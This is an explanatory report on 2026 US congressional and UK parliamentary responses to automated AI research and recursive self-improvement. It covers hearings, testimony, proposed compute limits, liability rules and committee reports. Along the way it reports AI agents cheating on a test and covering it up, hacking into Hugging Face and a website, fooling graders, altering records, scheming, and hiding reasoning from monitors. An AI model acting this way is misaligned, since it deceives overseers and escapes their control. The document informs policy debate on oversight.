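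These agents were taking a test, not designing a better model, so the incident is evidence about loss of control rather than self-improvement. It is still relevant to automated research because companies would rely on agents to run experiments and report the results, and would have less reason to trust those reports if their agents cheat and cover it up.

In another incident, OpenAI's models hacked into a German website in May and turned it into a message board, Irwin (2026) reported in September in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*. OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks without telling the public. At the hearing, Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that policymakers did not know how many incidents had occurred, because companies might never report some.

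### Letters and a private briefing

Members of Congress reacted to the incidents in several ways, not all of which left a formal record:

| Event | Date | On the formal record? | Did self-improvement come up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Democrats' letters | 10 August | No, but the letters are public | Indirectly, in a question about one model helping the next |
| Bernie Sanders's briefing for senators | Planned for 16 September | No, it was private | Unknown |
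| Senate subcommittee hearing, "Rogue AI" | 30 September | Yes | Yes, explicitly |
| House Science subcommittee hearing | 1 December | Yes | No sign of it in the title or witness list |
| Hearing of two House Oversight subcommittees | 2 December | Yes | No sign of it in the title |

Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and other House Democrats sent the letters. In one, they asked Speaker Mike Johnson for public hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. Two others, to OpenAI and Anthropic, contained 23 questions with a deadline of 24 August, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026). Twenty-nine members signed the letter to OpenAI.

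In 2026, one question the Democrats asked a company was whether a model had already left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. This would be close to recursive self-improvement, since one generation of AI would be shaping another, but the successor would be harder to control and not necessarily more capable. Jack Clark had warned the House China committee of a similar danger in 2025.

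They could not make it answer because, as Stanciuc points out, members of the minority party cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. Speaker Johnson and the Republican committee chairs controlled those decisions. Johnson had met Altman in June, when Altman urged Congress to fund AI testing instead of requiring approval for new models. Johnson called the meeting productive and said he favoured a "light touch" framework.

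*Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported on 10 September that Josh Hawley, a Republican with more authority, was investigating OpenAI. He sent the company 16 questions and said it was reckless to keep testing after detecting the agents' behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate queries (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). Hawley's deadline for answers was 1 October, the day after his hearing, so senators questioned witnesses before the company had to respond.

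Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, arranged a private hour-long briefing for senators of both parties with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. No one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). Hinton was well placed to explain self-improvement because he co-authored Chan and colleagues' paper on intelligence explosions. But a private briefing is even weaker evidence of what Congress heard than Schumer's 2023 forums, whose guests at least published written statements. The announcement names the guests and gives the general subject, the dangers of AI, but cannot show what they told senators.

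### The hearing and the absent witness

Hawley chaired the hearing as head of the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census, which is part of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs. The committee's page for the hearing, *Rogue AI* (2026), lists five witnesses and links to their written testimony. Besides Painter, they were Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo Research; Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI forecaster; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University; and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems.

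Hawley said he had also invited Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI told Roll Call (*Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026) that the invitation had arrived on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing, and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but private meetings are a poor substitute for sworn public testimony. Altman's absence mattered particularly for the discussion of self-improvement, because Kokotajlo told senators what OpenAI planned to do and no one from the company was there to confirm or correct him.

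The panel also had no one like Yann LeCun, who in 2023 gave senators reasons to think that human-level AI needed new inventions. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the witnesses mostly agreed that the most advanced systems would outgrow their developers' ability to control them. Gaudette was more restrained about the present. He said AI was making attacks on industrial systems faster and easier, but not necessarily inventing new ways to attack them. He gave the example of an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, which failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. His evidence was about hacking and has little bearing on how soon AI could do research.

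### Hobbhahn: possibly within two years

Hobbhahn told the subcommittee that leading laboratories could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years (by September 2028), and that models might then take a growing part in improving later models. He presented this as a possibility and did not give a probability.

He gave his reasons in a post published on the day of the hearing, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026). He cited a test in which Claude made the code for training a small AI model 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. He also cited Anthropic's figure that Claude now led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. His third example was an unreleased OpenAI model's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

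The first figure is directly relevant to self-improvement because faster training code lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. But it comes from one task with a clear score, and AI has improved fastest at tasks of that kind. Engineers have also had years to speed up the code for a company's largest models, so the gains there are probably much smaller than 52-fold.

The 26% figure is more relevant because it covers a whole company's research, but it measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the work gets done. If Claude finished its 26% instantly, the other 74% took as long as before, and the two parts could not overlap, the company would work only 1.35 times as fast. In practice, AI also helps with the parts that people lead, so the total effect could be larger. METR was still studying Anthropic's pace when Painter testified and did not publish its estimate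 of a doubling until November, so the senators had company figures but no outside measurement.

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives people to pursue its own goals. Hobbhahn argued that AI's abilities were growing faster than researchers' tools for detecting scheming. One such tool is the chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked how far AI was from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." The year before, researchers studying an OpenAI model had found reasoning that was partly not in English and that they could not fully understand. Hobbhahn said a company could train other models to translate it, but he considered this a very brittle solution.

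This worry becomes more serious if AI does the research. Hobbhahn describes a scheming model as a new kind of insider threat, and an automated researcher would have an insider's access to the training of the next model. If people could not follow its reasoning, they might not notice if it corrupted that training.

Hobbhahn's main request to Congress was to require "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers would have the same access as company employees and test models throughout development and internal use. He also wanted companies to monitor their AI systems and keep the systems' reasoning readable. Unlike most of the tests that witnesses proposed in 2023, embedded evaluations would cover models that a company uses only for its own research. Access to a model's reasoning would still be of limited use to evaluators if no one could read it, which was the problem Hobbhahn had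 described to Gallego.

### Kokotajlo: an even chance by the end of 2028

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. He told senators that Anthropic and OpenAI, which were racing each other to automate AI research, could succeed in any year from then on. He put the chance of success by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

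This forecast is a little more specific than Hobbhahn's and compatible with it. It also leaves a 50% chance that full automation takes longer than 27 months or never happens. Companies automated the coding part of research first, and Kokotajlo's short statement gave senators no evidence about how quickly they would automate the rest, such as choosing which experiments to run.

He spent more of his time on what automation would mean for human control. He said that about a thousand agents had attacked Hugging Face, and that companies with automated research would have swarms hundreds of times larger. That implies a few hundred thousand agents, well below Chan and colleagues' estimate of 2 million to 200 million automated researchers. He said people who now act like managers of AI employees would become more like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AI. They would depend on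 explanations written by AI while events kept speeding up. He quoted Dan Selsam, a prominent OpenAI researcher, who had admitted that he barely looked at raw code any more.

Kokotajlo gave three reasons why people would find it harder to notice that a system had the wrong goals:

- AI systems increasingly know when people are testing them, so their behaviour in a test will soon reveal almost nothing about how they will behave in new situations.
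- Their chains of thought are becoming less informative.
- They are becoming superhuman at hacking, and some have already tried to fool grading systems and alter records of what they did.

The Hugging Face incident partly supports the first reason. The agents misbehaved during a test, so testing did reveal a problem, but that test measured their hacking ability. According to Kokotajlo, they had earlier received reasonable-looking scores on tests meant to detect bad goals, which supports his view that good scores prove little. He compared alignment research to psychology rather than engineering, and warned that companies might mistake a temporary patch for a solution.

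Kokotajlo concluded that automating research would put "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs" that people use every day and that the military adopts. This argument does not require an intelligence explosion. He told senators that progress would speed up, but he did not give a rate or mention the evidence on r. Even if r is below 1 and progress slows, an AI workforce could still pass a hidden fault from one generation of models to the next. People would have more time to find the fault, which would reduce the danger but not remove it.

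### The forecast six weeks later

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress substantially. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast for automated researchers had given only an even chance that they would arrive before 2029, the same odds Kokotajlo gave the Senate.

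The change brought the most likely date forward by at least a year in under six weeks. A senator who had planned around Kokotajlo's 50% would have needed a new plan by mid-November. The main new evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. Forecasters should change their minds when they get better evidence, and this was closer to a direct measurement than anything the senators had heard. But such estimates are rough, as METR's widely varying figures for Anthropic showed the same month, and a forecast that moves so far on so little data could easily move back.

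### Cutting the computing power for research

The first of Kokotajlo's two recommendations was to force companies to reveal more. METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had spent six days on the premises. He compared this to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaurs that had escaped. LaCasse reports that he wanted companies to disclose incident logs, the computing power they devote to alignment and control research, and information that would help outsiders measure and predict how quickly AI was improving. Chan and colleagues had asked for similar data.

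Second, he recommended limiting research directly. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each used around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to, for example, 10%. Companies could use the rest to serve customers, lower their prices and study safety. He said Dario Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" but had not meaningfully done so, and he therefore wanted the government to intervene. If the policy was working, he said, progress towards automated research at the two companies should visibly slow.

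A company that had to cut research from 50% to 10% of its computing power would at first have a fifth as much for research. If its total computing power grew fourfold a year, the fastest rate that Ian Hogarth had described to the Lords committee in 2023, 10% of the new total would equal the old 50% after about 14 months. The company would still do less research than it would have without the limit, so it would reach each level of ability later. The length of the delay would depend on how quickly companies added chips.

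Kokotajlo's colleagues Larsen and Dean reached a similar figure for a slightly looser rule. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use it to put more durable policies in place.

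The limit would slow progress less if researchers could make large gains from small experiments. But automated researchers run on chips, so a limit that counted those chips as research would restrict how many of them a laboratory could run, as well as their experiments. It would not restrict the number of human researchers, so the policy is better suited to a laboratory that has automated its work.

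Deciding what counts as research would be harder. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company devotes 19% of its computing power to serving customers and also trains on 2% of that work. An auditor would have to decide whether that 2% was a service or research, and a company close to its limit would have a strong reason to call it a service.

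### The argument about China

The prospect of AI building AI led senators to debate whether limits would help China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not do the same. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted better safeguards and continued development. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said. Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly told the hearing that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life.

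Gallego doubted that China would race ahead without limits. He asked whether a country that had severely restricted the internet and social media would suddenly let rogue AI agents run wild in an economy and society it controls so tightly. He usefully challenged an assumption that other members had treated as obvious, but his question does not fully answer Peters. A government that censors the public internet might closely control agents there and still encourage its laboratories to automate research in private. Gallego's point better supports the view that China might accept an agreement, since its leaders also have a lot to lose from systems that nobody controls.

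Ernst was arguing against a pause, which Kokotajlo had not proposed. His plan would let companies continue to sell AI and do some research. But her concern still applies, because the plan was meant to slow the most advanced American research, and China could catch up if the delay is longer than the American lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, estimates the lead in research at only a few months, while the 15% limit was supposed to delay progress by a year.

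One reply from supporters of pacing is that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced technology to steal (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). Anyone who agrees with Ashley Hinson that Chinese laboratories steal American technology has some reason to accept this reply. It is less convincing to someone who thinks that Chinese researchers mostly make their own advances. Neither side gave the subcommittee a measurement that could settle the matter.

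Parrack makes the second reply in an article Forethought published a month after the hearing. He argues that the real American advantage is computing power for AI, which is about nine times China's. At that ratio, if American companies cut research to 10% of their computing power while Chinese companies used 50%, the Americans would still have 1.8 times as much for research. This answers Peters better than the first reply because it works even if China does not slow down. But Parrack treats each country's chips as a single pool, although rival American companies would be dividing theirs. His argument would also weaken if China built or bought chips faster than the United States did.

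### Liability for what agents do

Hawley focused on liability. He said he was unsure that AI would cause human extinction, but he was deeply concerned about attacks by AI agents. In his view, an AI agent is a product, and a company that makes one recklessly should pay if it shuts down a bank or a hospital's emergency room. The day before, AI executives at the White House had signed a voluntary commitment that President Trump called "morally binding". Hawley complained that the companies wanted to be exempt from competition law and to write their own rules, and he rejected both.

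Ohm said that existing laws on negligence, defective products and unfair business practices might cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but that many criminal laws require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote with people in mind. He recommended strict liability when an agent kills or injures someone or damages critical infrastructure, so a victim would not have to prove that the company had been careless.

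Strict liability would give companies a good reason to keep agents away from other people's computers, and it could make them more careful about handing research to AI. But a court can only act after someone has been harmed, and the harm might appear several model generations after the faulty model that caused it. By then, the company might be unable to trace the fault or pay for the damage. Liability is therefore better suited to another incident like the one involving Hugging Face than to the danger Kokotajlo described.

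Other senators came closer to addressing that danger when they asked about disclosure. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked witnesses about industry openness and incident reporting. Painter wanted companies to publish more about their models' abilities as well as their failures, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). His written evidence, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), stressed that policymakers needed reliable facts about what researchers had observed. Kim thought there was growing agreement that voluntary promises would not be enough. Richard Blumenthal promoted a bill for government testing of advanced AI.

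### The House hearings in December

On 2 December, two House Oversight subcommittees, one on cybersecurity and the other on economic growth and regulation, held a hearing on how to respond to cyber incidents involving AI. The hearing's title on the official page, the House Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026), covers attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but not automated research. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members also questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, at a series of hearings that week.

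The day before the Oversight hearing, Jay Obernolte led a House Science subcommittee hearing on how AI was improving American lives and advancing discovery. He had chaired the task force whose 2024 report did not address recursive self-improvement. The House Science Committee's *Innovation at Work* (2026) lists witnesses from a biotechnology company, a group working on accessibility for veterans and a space research company, along with the mathematician Terence Tao. Together they could tell members a lot about AI as a scientific tool, but none of them came from a company that was using AI to build its next model.

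## What did UK committees and ministers say about it in 2026?

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs a warning from the government's AI testers that companies were using AI to build their next models. He added that AI able to improve itself with no human involvement seemed a lot closer than it had a few months before. But the measures his office announced that day did not include a law on the most advanced AI. On 18 November, a Commons committee had criticised the lack of controls on how companies train models and use them internally, which is where automated AI research happens. Ministers had sounded far less worried in January, when one told the House of Lords that people still disagreed about whether superintelligence was achievable.

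### A question in the Lords in January

On 26 January, peers questioned a minister about superintelligent AI, in an exchange that Westminster Brief reproduces from Hansard. The minister said that both the definition and the feasibility of superintelligence were debated. She said the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, would help ministers identify new risks, including any path towards superintelligence.

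Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, urged the government to go further and start discussing safety controls with other countries. He said that companies were developing superintelligence without knowing the outcome, and that nothing was stopping them. He quoted the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on autonomous systems that might evade human control, and AISI's warning that the worst case was a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control."

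The minister agreed that international collaboration was critical, but said the UK believed in regulating the vast majority of AI "at the point of use", through bodies such as the data protection and medicines regulators. Like the sectoral regulation that the US House task force favoured in 2024, this approach does not cover automated AI research, which has no regulator.

A Liberal Democrat peer reminded her that Labour's manifesto had promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. Eighteen months after the election, the government had published neither a consultation nor a draft bill. She replied that ministers did not speculate about legislation in future sessions of Parliament. In November 2024, Lord Vallance had told the House of Lords that the government would introduce binding requirements.

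Another peer proposed a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, modelled on the inquiry into human embryology that the government set up under Mary Warnock in 1982. The peer worried that AISI was studying what the technology does rather than what it should do. The minister praised the institute's scientific work but did not address this concern.

Nobody in the exchange mentioned AI that does AI research. The minister came closest when she said AISI had seen AI capabilities rise sharply over 18 months and was tracking capabilities that would test the limits of human control. Her caution about superintelligence was reasonable, since experts disagree about it. But a government can find out how much of a company's research is done by AI without first settling whether superintelligence is possible.

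### Letters and a report on human rights in September

By September, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the break-in, and what rules required them to report such incidents.

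Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which allowed for a law but did not promise one.

Voluntary access to models also looked less secure. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Burnham faced questions about AI in the Commons and acknowledged "risks to national security".

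On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the report of an inquiry that began in July 2025. It draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten oral evidence sessions. The report concentrates on harms that people already suffer, such as sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic prisoners, and facial recognition in public places without consent. Self-improvement, superintelligence and loss of control do not appear in its summary or introduction.

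This focus follows from the committee's job. A company that scans someone's face may infringe that person's rights, but an AI system running experiments in a laboratory doesn't obviously infringe anyone's. Members also finished taking evidence before many of the year's most prominent events, and they admitted that "no report can keep pace with the accelerating change" AI was creating.

The human rights committee's proposals might still affect self-improvement. It wanted an AI bill, a ban on the most dangerous uses and a new regulator to oversee the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). It also thought that developers had too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, and that responsibility should rest with whoever is best able to prevent harm. In automated research, the developer is best able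 to do that. However, a model that never leaves the laboratory may not count as part of a supply chain, so the bill would have to mention internal use explicitly.

### The Commons report of 18 November

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee dealt more directly with what happens inside AI companies. The committee has 11 members from three parties and is chaired by Byrne, a Labour MP. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) is the first report from a long-term inquiry into AI.

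The inquiry opened on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns. Members immediately put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then questioned AISI and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). This was a better arrangement than at the US Senate hearing two weeks earlier, where nobody from OpenAI was there to answer Kokotajlo.

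Members approved the report on 10 November, four weeks after that session. Five days before the approval, METR had published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled, so members had little time to consider the best outside evidence on automated research.

#### What it says about the pace of risk

The committee wrote in its summary that the most capable models "are advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". It was more tentative in the first chapter, where it wrote that as AI improves, the risks from misuse, loss of control and cyber-attacks "may outpace our ability to understand, monitor and mitigate risk".

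The committee cites five answers from early in its oral evidence to support the claim that AI is advancing faster than risk management. These answers probably came from the former employees, who spoke first. They had inside knowledge of the companies but, like the insiders who testified to the US Senate in 2024, were not a typical sample of staff.

The claim compares how fast models improve with how fast a society's ability to manage risk grows. METR and AISI can estimate the first, but there is no agreed unit for the second. Testing time is one way to make the comparison concrete. Jack Clark told Congress in 2025 that checking a model for hidden behaviour would probably take a month. If a company produced a major new model every six months, that check would take up a sixth of the time between models. If research sped up sixfold and the check still took a month, the next model would be ready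 as soon as testers finished checking the last one.

The committee's summary does not explicitly mention AI that improves AI. It does call for controls at the stage where this would happen.

#### Internal use, incident reporting and a power to stop

The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety and made recommendations on each. Six of them could affect a company that automates its research. The right-hand column of this table gives the likely effect of closing each gap on a model that the company uses only for its own research:

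| Gap | Likely effect of closing it |
|---|---|
| No statutory powers of access to models | AISI could examine the model without the company's consent, if the powers covered unreleased models |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Outsiders could check the company's assurances about the model |
| Insufficient controls on internal deployment, training and containment | The company would have to follow rules while it used the model and trained the next one |
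| No evidence of safety before release | None, unless the company released the model |
| No mandatory incident reporting | The government would hear about an escape or an act of sabotage |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | The government could stop the company from using the model, if deployment included internal use |

The third gap is the most important for recursive self-improvement. Most proposals that legislators heard in 2023 and 2024 applied when a company released a model, but controls on internal deployment would apply earlier. Controls on training could go further, for example by requiring people to approve each new model before the company used it in the research.

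In describing this gap, the committee refers to "internal pre-release deployment", so it counts a company's own use of a model before public release as deployment. If the word has the same meaning in a power to halt deployment, that power would cover automated research. The four US senators who wrote the 2024 roadmap left "deployment" undefined.

Incident reporting would help less, because a company has no incident to report when its agents do a little more of the research each month and everything appears to go well. To track that change, the government would need regular figures on how companies divide research between people and AI.

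The first gap the committee identifies is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Until ministers define these, even an official with the power to halt a company's research would have no agreed standard for using it. The committee also calls for better protection of whistleblowers, which could help because employees may notice a dangerous change before any test detects it.

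#### Trust, and the limits of British law

The report justifies safety rules partly as a way to promote growth. The committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth, and calculates that the economy could be up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Members argue that Britain will get these benefits only if people trust AI, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust.

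Trust is a good reason to regulate products that people choose whether to use. It can also matter for models that customers never see, since the Hugging Face incident began in an internal test and still became public. The argument's bigger weakness is that a company could automate its research for years without an incident, so customers would have no reason to lose trust while the risk grew.

Another difficulty, which the committee acknowledges, is that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the leading models beyond the reach of UK law. Parliament could ban a company from selling a model in Britain, but it could not easily stop that company from using the model for research in California. This is one reason the committee thought domestic law had to be combined with four other approaches: a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights,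 criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It began taking evidence on the convention when it published the report, because the UK takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

### Burnham's evidence on 30 November

The Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons select committees, questions the prime minister. Burnham first appeared before it three days after a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said had been carried out with AI tools. According to the committee's official transcript, *Oral evidence* (2026), Byrne told him that the urgent debate of the past month was about companies "beginning to use AI to improve AI, without humans in the loop". He asked how Burnham would deal with systems that were advancing faster than people could make them safe.

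Burnham said he wanted to start "a new conversation about AI". He then quoted from a four-page letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. The institute wrote that companies had begun using AI to help develop new models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up their work. It said that how far this would go was highly uncertain, as was whether AI could build more capable AI "without any human involvement", its definition of recursive self-improvement. It also thought, while again stressing its uncertainty, that AI could improve faster than people's "ability to oversee and control" it if nothing changed.

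Between reading out these two parts of the letter, Burnham added his own comment that the prospect of full automation appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". AISI's researchers had reported faster development, but the passages he read out contain no estimate of how close full automation is.

Byrne also went further than the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Technical primer* came out the same day. The primer describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI systems propose and test their own ideas. But people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so it was too early to say humans were out of the loop.

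The dispute is partly about definitions. AISI used the term "recursive self-improvement" only for full automation, which had not happened. Under a wider definition, what AISI told the prime minister meant that recursive self-improvement had already begun and was having an effect.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) used the term differently again. In it, Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" as AI advanced towards systems that could build themselves "without human control". Human control is different from human involvement. A company could automate all of its research and still be able to shut it down. Its staff could also approve every step without understanding it, which is close to the future that Kokotajlo had described to the Senate. A law that required only human involvement would not prevent that second case.

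#### Four principles and a question about redactions

Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents rapidly.
- Independent experts check how developers manage the risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories.
- Developers build AI for good purposes and keep it from people who would misuse it.

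Placing experts inside laboratories resembles the "embedded evaluations" that Hobbhahn had asked the Senate for in September. These principles are milder than the global ban that PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* had urged Burnham's government to pursue.

Byrne welcomed the principles and said they echoed his committee's report, but he asked whether companies would accept them. In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a longer extract from the exchange, he said that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it used AI "to keep AI safe". He was right about the redactions but wrong about the subject of the evidence. The evaluator, METR, had been studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation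 from that study put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he added that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people there thought intervention was needed. "Even they are becoming worried that things are accelerating", he said. His office reported that he had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before the hearing. The Lords committee had warned in 2024 against relying on a narrow group of industry experts, and that concern arguably applies here too. Burnham also had separate advice from AISI, but AISI depends on companies for access to their models.

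The measures Burnham's office announced were mostly voluntary or international. He would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20. AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The only bill in the announcement, on cyber security, would require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours and extend existing rules to data centres and IT providers. It would not limit how companies use AI to develop AI.

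### What had AISI measured?

AISI's letter includes a measurement of accelerating progress, but in hacking and cyber defence rather than AI research. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that AISI had found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* had given the eight-month figure for performance "in some areas".

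Shortening the doubling time from eight months to five makes a large difference. If models start at one-hour tasks, an eight-month doubling time means they can manage tasks of about 2.8 hours after one year and 8 hours after two. With a five-month doubling time, they can manage tasks of about 5.3 hours after one year and about 28 hours after two.

Faster progress at cyber tasks could result from AI speeding up AI research, but also from companies buying more chips or training their models harder on programming, so one cannot tell from the measurement how much of the change is due to AI. In its study, METR came closer by trying to separate AI's contribution from other causes, though for only one company. The passages that Burnham read to MPs do not identify the evidence behind AISI's statement that AI was accelerating development.

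Burnham also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. This shows that criminals or hostile states were using AI more, or that victims had become better at recognising its use, but it is not evidence that AI was improving itself.

*Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes what may be the letter's most important statement. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration or of recursive self-improvement "may only become available once it is already under way". The Lords committee had asked AISI in 2024 for indicators that would warn of an uncontrollable escalation. AISI's primer discusses what evidence would help governments keep track, but AISI's leaders were now telling the prime minister that the clearest signs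 might come too late to serve as a warning.

### How far Parliament had moved since 2024

In 2024 the Lords committee judged that catastrophe was not likely within three years and that fears for human survival were exaggerated. The Commons committee gives no probabilities in its summary. It says that risk management is falling behind, which could be true even if a catastrophe were very unlikely. The two reports therefore contradict each other on likelihood less clearly than their tone suggests. The Commons committee did have evidence that the Lords lacked, because AI agents had since broken out of test environments and got into government systems. These incidents make loss of control more plausible, but they do not show how probable a catastrophe is.

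The reports differ more clearly on the burden of proof. The Lords committee asked AISI to work out how a catastrophe might happen and what signs would precede it, and meanwhile treated the lack of a known path to one as a reason for calm. The Commons committee expects developers to show evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, and wants an independent party to check that evidence. This is closer to the rule for nuclear power stations that Stuart Russell had described to the Lords committee.

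Developers may be unable to meet that burden. In its letter, AISI found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute as seeing "significant limitations" in existing methods. Parliament might in effect ban such systems by demanding proof, but if it accepted weaker evidence, someone would have to decide how much risk was tolerable. The Commons committee says this decision belongs to the government, accountable to Parliament, and lists the lack of a standard for tolerable risk as the first of its ten gaps.

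The two committees are closer on legal duties than the change in mood might suggest. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* noted at the time that the Lords committee also wanted mandatory safety tests, but most of the powers that committee proposed would have applied when a model was released. The Commons committee wants statutory powers, a general duty to prevent harm, and regulation of companies' internal use of models as well.

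The committee gave the same reason that Donelan had given the Lords in 2024 when she described AISI's limits. AISI is not a regulator, so it cannot compel a company to hand over a model, disclose an incident or accept its judgement when they disagree about safety. By convention, ministers have until about 18 January 2027 to reply.

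## What have legislators proposed to do about self-improving AI?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed to monitor, test, limit or ban AI that builds AI, and a Labour MP had introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. None of these proposals had become law. The bill most directly about self-improvement would bind only companies that agree to government testing. The draft with the strongest powers would be mandatory, but most of it would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it.

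| Proposal | What it covers | What triggers it | Who must do what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | "Automated AI development capabilities", among other dangers | Results from a federal testing programme | Officials analyse the results and recommend standards and licences | Introduced in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Catastrophic risk; automated research only by implication | A developer's size | Developers assess risks, undergo audits and report incidents | Introduced 23 July; Trahan has since revised it |
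| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (Whitesides, Harrigan) | AI that can do AI research autonomously | A voluntary testing agreement | Developers disclose how they used AI; officials test models and track trends | Introduced in the House in late August |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Self-improving AI | Building it before federal safeguards exist | Developers refrain or face criminal penalties | Planned as of late September |
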